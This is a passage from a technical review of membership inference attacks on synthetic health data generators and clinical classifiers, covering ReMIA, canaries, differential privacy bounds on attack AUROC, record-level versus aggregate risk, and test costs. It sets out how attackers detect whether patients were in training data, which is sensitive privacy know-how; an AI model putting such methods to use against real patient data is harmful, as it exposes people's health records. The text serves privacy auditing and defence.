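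A hospital with 2,000 patients would train each of the two generators on 1,000. If it instead put about 667 patients in both training sets, each generator would train on about 1,333, which is closer to the size of the final generator's training set. The test would then use the roughly 1,333 patients who were in only one of the two sets.

The attacker in this game is unrealistic because they know that each record was in exactly one of the two training sets and have both synthetic datasets, whereas a real attacker has only one release. A ReMIA score therefore measures how strongly the generator depends on its training records rather than estimating a particular attacker's success.

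Scassola and colleagues compared ReMIA with other attacks on generators trained on 1,000 records. They used US census, UK census and California housing data, none of it medical. The table gives AUROCs for the US census. Each of the last two columns is for a single target record, chosen as either typical or an extreme outlier.

| Generator | DOMIAS | ReMIA | Shadow models, typical record | Shadow models, outlier |
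|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.828 |
| SynthPop | 0.595 | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.790 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.660 | 0.803 |
| ARF | 0.533 | 0.592 | 0.512 | 0.626 |
| CTGAN | 0.510 | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.592 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.504 | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.511 |

(SynthPop generates one variable after another, ARF uses random forests, and PrivBayes is a differentially private version of BayNet.)

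ReMIA scored higher than DOMIAS in every row. Across all three datasets, ReMIA scored above 0.5 in every repetition for 24 of 33 combinations of generator and dataset, compared with 22 for DOMIAS and 3 for a distance check. For any one combination, an attacker guessing at random would score above 0.5 in all four repetitions about 6% of the time.

But ReMIA is a poor substitute for attacking outliers. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the shadow-model results for typical records but only 0.17 with those for outliers, which is compatible with no relationship. The shadow-model AUROC for outliers was on average 16 percentage points higher than ReMIA's, though part of that gap comes from the choice of target rather than the strength of the attack. A low ReMIA score is another lower limit on how well an attacker could do, but it is practical for a custodian to compute.

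### Testing the attack on a known leak

A custodian can check whether an attack would have found a leak by running it on data known to leak, as a positive control. If the attack fails on those data, its failure on the real generator is not evidence that the generator is safe.

The simplest control is a fake release in which a share $p$ of the records are copies of training records and the rest are fresh real records. A perfect copy detector ranks the copied members above everyone else and guesses about the others, so its AUROC is:

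$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

The custodian can vary $p$ to find the smallest leak the test can detect. With 1,000 members and 1,000 held-out records, a guessing attacker's AUROC has a standard error of 0.013, so a result must be at least about 0.526 to be distinguishable from chance. That requires a $p$ of about 5%. A release could therefore contain exact copies of 50 of the 1,000 patients' records without a detectable rise in AUROC, even if the attacker identifies every copy.

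Some attacks fall far below the $(1+p)/2$ line. In the clinical time series study, four attacks with reference data barely detected releases made up entirely of real patients' records. In Scassola's experiments, by contrast, every attack followed the line closely.

The distance check passed the control with exact copies but then flagged only 3 of the 33 real combinations. Exact copies are the easiest leak to find, so passing this control shows only that a test isn't broken. When Scassola and colleagues instead added noise to every real record, the distance check did poorly, while the outlier attack still found a strong signal. A useful set of controls would therefore include noisy copies and single revealing values, such as the unique country, as well as exact copies.

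### Planting canaries

Another kind of control uses canaries, which are items added to the training data that a model could reproduce only by memorising them. Haney and colleagues describe a version with fake patients. The custodian makes up a set of records, adds a random half of them to the training data, and checks whether an attacker can tell from the synthetic data which half was added. The custodian can test many canaries with one training run, so this takes far less computation than retraining the generator for each target.

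The choice of canaries affects the result. Haney's team found that attacks were much more successful on canaries designed to be conspicuous than on ordinary records. For example, some generators take the list of possible values for a column from the training data, so a canary with a unique value can show up in the output, as the Dutch census record did. Testing a single training run can also miss some attacks that work over many runs.

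The random labels that Stibbe and colleagues added to patients' histories are canaries too. Their deliberately overfitted model was large enough for about 230,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, but they trained it on only 1,000. The average memorisation score for those patients was 0.969, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the right label. For 28,560 held-out patients, the average was −0.002. The model often gave one label a high probability for these patients too, but that label was wrong about half the time.

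The team also checked whether this model would reproduce actual medical events by giving it part of a patient's history and having it generate a continuation. As the model received more of the history, its continuations became almost perfect for training patients but improved only slightly for held-out patients and stayed poor.

Because the overfitting was so extreme, the experiment doesn't show whether the score would detect weaker memorisation, or memorisation of only a few patients. It also doesn't show that the patients with the highest scores are the easiest to reconstruct, because nearly all the training scores were close to 1 and varied too little to compare. Memorising a label is not the same as memorising a diagnosis. The score comes from the model's internal probabilities, so it can be high even if nothing about the patient appears in the released synthetic data.

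### The limit from above

Better attacks and controls make a failed attack more convincing, but they can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. Differential privacy can limit the success of every possible attack. Haney and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary because attacks establish a lower bound on the risk and differential privacy guarantees an upper bound.

A training procedure satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if replacing one training record with another changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. At ε = 0.1 that factor is 1.105, so a 10% probability could rise to at most about 11%.

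This limits the AUROC for one target record. Suppose the custodian trains many generators, half with the target and half with another record in its place. The attacker examines each generator's output and says "member" or "non-member". The TPR is the share of "member" answers when the target was in training, and the FPR is the share when it wasn't.

An answer of "member" is one possible outcome, so its probability can grow by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ when the target is in training:

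$$\text{TPR} \le e^\varepsilon\,\text{FPR}$$

*That which we call private* (2019) starts its own bound from this inequality. The same rule applies to an answer of "non-member":

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^\varepsilon\,(1 - \text{TPR})$$

Both inequalities hold at every threshold, so the whole ROC curve must lie on or below two straight lines. One rises steeply from (0, 0), and the other climbs gently to (1, 1). They meet where the TPR is $t = e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ and the FPR is $1-t$. To the left of that corner, the area under the lines is a triangle of width $1-t$ and height $t$. To the right is a strip of width $t$ whose average height is $(1+t)/2$. The total is:

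$$\frac{t(1-t)}{2} + \frac{t(1+t)}{2} = t$$

No attack on one record can therefore have an AUROC above:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}$$

*Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) proves that $t$ is also an upper limit on an attacker's accuracy, and that attackers can reach this limit against some algorithms. One such algorithm publishes only "in" or "out" about the target and is correct with probability $t$. An attacker who uses that output as the score gets an AUROC of exactly $t$, so no general upper limit based on ε alone can be lower.

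The limit also covers the usual test with many patients and one generator, as an average over random splits and training runs. Take a member and a non-member, and swap them before training. By symmetry, the chance that the original member still has the higher score is then 1 − AUROC. The swap changes one training record, so the AUROC is at most $e^\varepsilon(1-\text{AUROC})$, which rearranges to the same formula. (Some definitions of differential privacy add or remove a record instead of replacing it. A swap then counts as two changes, and this version of the limit needs 2ε.)

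Many generators satisfy only a weaker version of differential privacy, with a second parameter δ that allows a small extra probability of failure. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the corresponding lines, and the area under them is $1-(1-\delta)^2/(1+e^\varepsilon)$. At a common value such as δ = 0.00001, δ has a negligible effect on this area.

### What the limit is at different values of ε

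The table gives the highest possible AUROC under pure differential privacy and two other limits that follow from the same inequalities. The last column gives the greatest confidence an attacker could have that a target is a member if 1% of the people they consider are members.

| ε | Highest AUROC | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest confidence at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
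| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 15% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 0.1, the best possible attacker does barely better than guessing. At ε = 3, the AUROC limit allows almost perfect separation of members from non-members, but the limits in the other two columns still give some protection against confident claims that a person's record was in the training data. At ε = 10, none of the three limits gives meaningful protection.

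A generator may leak much less than a high limit allows, because the limit has to cover the worst algorithm that satisfies the definition, the most exposed record, and an attacker who knows every other record in the training data. Most generators are far from that worst case. The strongest attack on PrivBayes at ε = 10 had an AUROC of 0.511, while the limit is 0.99995. The true risk could be almost anywhere between those two values.

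The limit is tighter for small ε, but the data may then be less useful. In the Gen-LRA benchmark, the differentially private generator PATE-GAN used ε = 1. Gen-LRA's average AUROC against it was about 0.518, the lowest of any generator and well under the limit of 0.731. But PATE-GAN also produced the least useful data. Classifiers trained on it had an average AUROC of about 0.59 on real records, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

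An attack can also test a claimed ε. If its AUROC is $A$, the true ε must be at least $\ln(A/(1-A))$, apart from sampling error. An AUROC of 0.80 implies an ε of at least 1.4, so a vendor who claimed ε = 1 would have made a mistake in the proof or the code. A TPR at a low FPR can rule out even more values of ε. For the Dutch census record, the AUROC of 0.96 from checking one column rules out only values of ε below about 3.2, but a TPR of 0.92 with an FPR of 0 would break the first inequality at any ε.

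### When a patient has several records

The guarantee covers whatever unit the custodian chose when setting up the training, and this is often one row of the table. If each row is a hospital admission, a patient with $k$ admissions contributes $k$ rows. Replacing them one at a time multiplies the allowed change by $e^\varepsilon$ at each step, so the total factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and the limit for the patient becomes:

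$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}}{1+e^{k\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 0.5 per admission, the limit is 0.622 for a patient with one admission and 0.953 for a patient with six. The protection is therefore weakest for the patients admitted most often, who may also have the most distinctive histories.

A custodian can avoid this by applying differential privacy to whole patients. This usually means capping the number of admissions each patient contributes and adding enough noise to hide all of a patient's admissions together. A reported ε is hard to interpret unless the custodian states whether it covers an admission or a patient.

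### Whether differentially private data still need testing

The consensus panel's recommendation R9 says that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to 0, and that custodians should test differentially private data in the same way as any other synthetic data. The panel's median rating for this recommendation was 5 out of 5, with an interquartile range of 1. Pilgram and colleagues report that researchers disagree widely about what counts as a small ε. The papers they cite use or accept values from 0.1 to 10, which correspond to AUROC limits from 0.525 to almost 1. One government application used a value above 18.

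R9 doesn't define "close to 0", but the formula gives one way to do so. To guarantee an AUROC below 0.55 for every patient, a custodian would need a per-patient ε of at most 0.2.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) agree in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the usual ways of translating ε into risk work badly, but they attribute the problem to the translation. A single ε bounds the attacker's ROC curve with two straight lines, while the noise in a real training procedure often keeps the curve well below them. They instead use f-differential privacy, which retains the whole curve.

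A limit on AUROC calculated from ε can be much higher than one calculated from the noise itself. Suppose a custodian publishes one statistic and adds normally distributed noise whose standard deviation equals the most that any one patient could change the statistic. The attacker then has to tell apart two normal distributions whose means are at most one standard deviation apart, so the highest possible AUROC is 0.76. The same noise corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, and the formula based on ε gives a limit of 0.99. Both limits are correct, but the one based on ε leaves out most of what the custodian knew about the noise.

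In a June 2026 interview for SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, Kulynych and his co-author Jean Louis Raisaro give a similar example, a setting where the standard conversion put the maximum risk at 99% and their method put it at 26%. These figures are for attacks such as re-identification, so they aren't AUROCs. Raisaro also co-wrote the consensus framework. The two positions are compatible, because R9 rules out ε as a stand-alone measure of risk, and Kulynych and colleagues' method replaces it with a more precise measure.

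According to the interview, values of ε as high as 100 often limit practical attacks well. This again infers safety from failed attacks, and using differential privacy doesn't make that inference stronger. The outlier attack on PrivBayes at ε = 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.80, whereas an evaluation using only DOMIAS would have found 0.60.

A tighter proven limit on how well an attack can do would reduce the need for failed attacks as evidence of safety, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing would still be necessary, because the limit holds only if the software does what the proof describes, and an attack that exceeds the limit is often the only sign that the software doesn't.

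## Average risk and the risk to one patient

An AUROC that pools many patients measures their average risk. A custodian may also want to know whether any single patient is easy to identify. Researchers use the name AUROC for the risk to one patient too, although they calculate it from different comparisons.

### Two measurements with one name

The aggregate AUROC uses one trained model and is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random held-out record. The record-level AUROC uses one record and many models, half of them trained with the record and half without it. It is the probability that the record scores higher on a random model trained with it than on a random model trained without it.

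The aggregate AUROC is a probability over the random choice of the two patients. The record-level AUROC keeps the patient fixed and is a probability over repeated training runs, which differ in the other patients in the data, the network's starting parameters and, for a generator, the synthetic dataset drawn from it.

The aggregate AUROC can be near 0.5 even when some patients have a record-level AUROC near 1. One reason is that the aggregate averages over all members, so a few exposed patients barely change it. In the earlier example, 1% of members scored above every non-member, but the aggregate AUROC was only 0.505.

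Large differences between patients can also hide the effect of membership. Suppose every patient's score rises by 1 when they are in the training data, and varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.2. Patients' typical scores vary with a standard deviation of 10. The record-level AUROC is then 0.9998 for every patient, because it compares the same patient's scores with and without membership. The aggregate AUROC is 0.53, because which of two patients scores higher depends almost entirely on their typical scores.

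An attacker who knew each patient's typical score could subtract it and achieve an AUROC far above 0.53. The record-level AUROC assumes the attacker has this knowledge, which usually requires shadow models.

### Seven clinical datasets and 200 models for each

In June 2026, Knolle and colleagues reported record-level results for seven clinical datasets. Their models were diagnostic classifiers rather than generators, and predicted a disease or another outcome from a patient's record.

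| Dataset | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 |

For each dataset, 200 models were trained, each on a random half of the patients, so every patient was a member for 100 models and a non-member for the other 100. The attacker submits a record to a model and notes the model's confidence $p$ in the correct label. The score is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, whose distribution is closer to normal than that of $p$.

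If the scores are normally distributed both with and without the record in training, the difference between two random scores is also normal. The probability that it is positive is:

$$\text{AUROC}(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

The parameters $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the record's scores on models trained with it, and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores on models trained without it. The function $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

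Suppose a rare patient's record has an average score of 3 when it is in training (a confidence of about 95%) and 1 when it isn't (about 73%), with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases. The fraction is 2/1.13 = 1.77, and the AUROC is 0.96. For a common patient with averages of 3.1 and 3.0 and the same standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.54.

With 100 models of each kind, the standard error of a record's AUROC is about 0.014 at an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.041 at 0.5. Among thousands of patients, some will therefore appear moderately exposed just by chance. To account for this, *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) uses the lower end of each record's 95% confidence interval, or 0.5 if that is higher. An AUROC of 0.96 would become 0.93, and one of 0.58 would become 0.50.

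### From records to patients

Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the highest AUROC among their records, because identifying any one record reveals that the patient was in the training data. They also kept all of a patient's records together when splitting the data. In their first experiments they had split by record, which underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

Taking the highest AUROC among a patient's records inflates the estimate more for patients with many records. EMBED has about 18 mammograms per patient. If 18 independent records all had a true AUROC of 0.5, the highest estimate would average about 0.57. Mammograms of the same person are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

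Askari and Golnari (2026) measured this effect in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, using small classifiers trained on the output of fixed image encoders, which turn a chest X-ray into a list of numbers. When they assigned membership at random, 1% of patients still scored above about 0.606. Under the highest-value rule, the number of images a patient had accounted for 19% to 33% of the variation in patients' scores. When they used the average over a patient's images or one random image instead, it accounted for at most 4%, except with one classifier, where the figures were 14% and 11%. Most of the apparent extra risk to patients with many X-rays therefore came from the highest-value rule.

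The highest value can also understate the patient's risk, because an attacker could combine the evidence from all of the patient's records. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), an attack on a clinical language model had an aggregate AUROC of 0.900 for single notes and 0.992 when it used all of a patient's notes.

### How many patients were exposed

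Knolle and colleagues found a small group of highly exposed patients in every dataset, even though the aggregate AUROCs were close to 0.5. Their aggregate attack already corrected for each record's typical score, so dilution more likely explains the gap. They report that even an aggregate TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.01%, did not adequately reveal the risk to these patients.

The share of exposed patients grew with the capacity of the model. These are the results for the skin images, where each image counted as one patient because the dataset has no patient identifiers:

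| Network | Share with an AUROC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Wide residual network, smaller | 0 |
| Wide residual network, larger | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64-pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128-pixel images | 1 in 10 |

The number of parameters can't explain the whole increase. The models in the last two rows are the same type of transformer but take different image sizes, and the one that takes 128-pixel images was pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs. The trend on CheXpert was similar, but the risk was lower.

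Longer training can have the same effect. Askari and Golnari trained one neural network on CheXpert for either 5 or 30 passes through the data. Its diagnostic performance was the same in both cases, but the aggregate attack AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.907, and the share of patients at 0.9 or above rose from 2.9% to 59.3%.

Their main CheXpert results show how loosely the aggregate AUROC tracks the number of exposed patients:

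| Encoder and classifier | Aggregate AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Patients at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.653 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.698 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| DINOv2, neural network | 0.827 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |

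The linear RAD-DINO classifier and the BiomedCLIP neural network had almost the same aggregate AUROC, but the neural network exposed twice as many patients by the record-level measure. Its TPR at a low FPR was lower, so a ranking by TPR would have rated the linear classifier as the greater risk.

A high record-level AUROC doesn't make an attacker certain. For the rare patient with an AUROC of 0.96, the attacker would detect membership 57% of the time at an FPR of 1%. If the attacker had put the chance of membership at 1% beforehand, a claim that the patient was a member would be correct only slightly more than a third of the time. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), TUM's press release about the Nature study, however, says attackers could link some patients to the models with almost 100% certainty.

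### Which groups were overrepresented

Knolle and colleagues also looked at who was in the most exposed 1% of records. If risk were equal, 1% of each group's records would be there. The relative increases they report imply these approximate shares:

| Group | Increase over the expected number | Share of the group's records in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients with cancer | 18% | 1.2% |
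| Black emergency patients | 31% | 1.3% |
| Emergency patients with Medicaid | 126% | 2.3% |
| Mammograms of extremely dense breasts | 755% | 8.6% |
| Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer | 1,179% | 12.8% |

The mammogram models predicted breast density and never received the tumour findings, yet records with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common in the top 1% as expected. About 87% of the mammograms with suspicious findings were still outside that top 1%.

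The largest excess risks were mostly in groups that made up less than 20% of a dataset. The correlation between group size and excess risk was only weak to moderate, so size probably explains only part of the excess. Race comparisons for the mammograms are hard to interpret because breast density may confound them. The pattern agrees with the DOMIAS result on a minority of heart-failure patients, which did involve a generator.

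Askari and Golnari tested whether the demographic information in an image causes the exposure. When they removed the demographic information that a linear model could read, the aggregate attack AUROC barely changed (from 0.698 to 0.700 for one neural network, and from 0.907 to 0.913 for another). Unusual findings and a lack of similar patients predicted risk better. Without the highest-value rule, though, all the features together explained only 7% to 30% of the variation in risk between patients.

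### Incomplete records and differential privacy

An attacker may have only part of a patient's record. Knolle and colleagues simulated this by setting the missing values to zero. In one test, they kept 20 of the 64 emergency department features, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. In another, they kept one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram. Attacks generally became weaker, but some patients still had high AUROCs.

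*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* proposes a related criterion, that details that reveal membership shouldn't also be enough to identify one person. A rare diagnosis, for example, could both reveal membership and identify the patient.

Differential privacy lowered the risk in the experiments on electrocardiograms and mammograms. Knolle and colleagues applied it to single records, although many patients had several. Most patients' AUROCs stayed below the limit for one record, but at ε = 1 some exceeded it. Applying differential privacy to all of a patient's records together would prevent this. Chance may also have pushed some AUROCs over the limit, since each patient's AUROC was the highest of several noisy estimates.

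### The attack on public X-ray models

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available models, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used 25,000 X-rays from each dataset and relied on a third public model to estimate how confident a model should be about each image. The aggregate AUROC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these values aren't comparable with results from a random split. The two datasets swapped roles between the attacks, so a score that depended only on the hospital, and not on the model, would have given an AUROC above 0.5 in one attack and equally far below it in the other. Both AUROCs were above 0.5, so the scores depended at least partly on the models. The models might have memorised their training data, but each could also have been more confident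 about X-rays from the hospital that supplied that data.

### What carries over to generators

An average can hide a few exposed patients in any kind of model, and the limits that differential privacy sets also apply to generators. The shares of exposed patients found for classifiers don't carry over to generators, because they depend on those classifiers and how long they were trained.

Knolle and colleagues expect their type of attack to work on generative models with little or no change, and they suggest record-level tests of generators as future research. This is reasonable if the attacker can obtain a record's probability from the generator. An attacker with only a synthetic dataset has to estimate that probability from a limited number of records, which should weaken the attack.

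The closed-form formula may also fail. For the Dutch census record, an attacker who checked one column had an AUROC of 0.96, but the formula gives 0.9997 because these yes-or-no scores are far from normally distributed. For generators, it is safer to compare the scores directly and check the formula against the result. Askari and Golnari did this for their classifiers, and the two values agreed.

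### Record-level tests on generators

Researchers have mostly used census data for record-level tests on generators, as in Yao and colleagues' attacks on BayNet. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a record-level AUROC can be an average that hides risk.

The usual test draws a new set of other people each time it trains a generator. The 31-year-old cancer patient might be the only young man in one training set and one of four young men in another, so his record-level AUROC averages over both situations. But a hospital about to release data has one particular training set. Guépin and colleagues therefore kept the other records fixed, replaced only the target with another record, and changed the random seed between runs.

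For SynthPop on US census data, 94% of the records with an AUROC above 0.8 in the fixed dataset were at or below 0.8 in the usual test. Across two generators and two census datasets, this share ranged from 67% to 94%. These percentages include only records whose risk the usual test underestimated. Since that test approximates an average over training sets, it must also overstate the risk for some records. Knolle and colleagues redrew the other patients, as the usual test does, so their results have the same limitation.

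Fixing the dataset also showed the effect of a much stronger attacker, who knows all the other training records but not whether the target's is included. Over 500 random targets, this knowledge raised the mean AUROC from 0.601 to 0.792, compared with an increase from 0.600 to 0.636 in the usual test. Few real attackers would know this much, but differential privacy is designed to withstand one who does.

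### Patients spread over linked tables

In the example with customers and transactions, Ward and colleagues used an attack that scores all of a person's linked rows together. A neural network trained on the synthetic data compresses each person's rows into a short list of numbers. The attack then measures how close the target's list is to the nearest synthetic person's.

They tested it on census, Airbnb and airline data, with 1,000 people in training and 1,000 held out. The table compares it with the best result from attacks on the main table alone:

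| Generator and data | AUROC, one table | AUROC, linked rows | TPR with no false positives, one table | TPR with no false positives, linked rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelDiff, California census | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0% | 15% |
| ClavaDDPM, airline | 0.69 | 0.66 | 7% | 17% |
| ClavaDDPM, Airbnb | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0% | 1% |

(RelDiff is a diffusion model that also generates the links between tables.)

On the California data, the attack that used the linked rows had a lower AUROC but identified about 150 people with no false positives. A custodian who compared only the AUROCs would have judged the less dangerous attack to be the greater threat. Using the linked rows did not help against RelDiff on the airline data, where both attacks had an AUROC of about 0.5 and identified nobody with certainty.

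An attack can also expose rows that look safe alone by scoring them with the rest of a person's data. When Ward and colleagues attacked only the secondary table of the Airbnb data, the AUROC was 0.51. Scoring those rows as part of each person's full record raised it to 0.79. The same could happen to hospital admissions linked to a patient table, but none of these datasets contains health records. Each AUROC also summarizes many people, so it doesn't show how exposed a particular person would be if the custodian retrained the generator.

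### Whom to test

Testing every patient with separate shadow models is expensive, so some evaluators test only the patients they expect to be most exposed. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, choose them by measuring the average distance from each real record to its five nearest neighbours. They then attack the ten most isolated records. The mean record-level AUROCs were much higher than for ten random records:

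| Data and generator | Random records | Isolated records |
|---|---|---|
| UK census, BayNet | 0.535 | 0.858 |
| UK census, SynthPop | 0.732 | 0.879 |
| US census, BayNet | 0.618 | 0.810 |
| US census, SynthPop | 0.613 | 0.804 |

The consensus panel rejects this kind of selection. In recommendation R2, it says that disclosure measures "should not be calculated on a pre-selected subset" of "vulnerable" records but on all records. The recommendation's median rating was 5 out of 5, with an interquartile range of 1. Pilgram and colleagues argue that the chosen records may not be the most vulnerable. For example, someone with a rare age and postcode but a very common diagnosis could be easy to identify without their other attributes being easy to infer. The highest risk can therefore be found only by measuring the risk for everyone.

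*Achilles' Heels* shows that isolation is a useful guide to membership risk, but not that it finds everyone at high risk. The large unexplained variation in the X-ray study suggests that it could miss many people. Selecting targets by isolation causes a problem only when the attack fails and the custodian applies that result to everyone.

Sidorenko and Tiwald (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, tested membership inference attacks on two isolated US census records. They work for MOSTLY AI, which makes the generator. The highest AUROC was 0.635, and the AUROC of that attack fell to 0.501 when the generator replaced rare categories and clipped extreme numbers. This is good evidence that the protection worked for those two people, but much weaker evidence about the other 998 in the sample, some of whom may be exposed by an unusual combination of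 common values.

A custodian can follow R2 by measuring the record-level AUROC for every patient and reporting how many patients have a high one, instead of reporting one average. An aggregate AUROC alone would include everyone but could still hide the patients whom Meeus and colleagues are trying to find.

### The cost of training hundreds of generators

The attack by Meeus and colleagues trains new shadow models for each target and needed 1.5 to 6 hours of computing per target, or up to 250 days for 1,000 records. Knolle and colleagues use the same 200 models for every patient, so their design needs much less computing for a large dataset. They estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They limited the computing time by using small images and mostly small networks.

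The same design would make it practical to test every patient when the generator trains in minutes, but this could still be impractical for a large generator. One training run of RelDiff took Ward and colleagues 48 hours on an H200 processor, so 200 runs would take 400 days on one processor. The runs are independent, so 50 processors could finish them in eight days.

Training fewer generators saves money but makes each patient's AUROC less precise. With 20 generators, ten trained with each patient and ten without, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.5 is 0.13, so many patients would seem exposed by chance. Canaries need fewer training runs, but they measure the risk to invented records rather than to real patients.

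A custodian who can't test everyone could test the most isolated patients, for a better chance of finding a leak, and a separate random sample, to estimate how common high risk is. That estimate can be imprecise. If none of 100 random patients has a high record-level AUROC, the 95% upper limit on the share who do is still about 3%, or 300 people in a dataset of 10,000.
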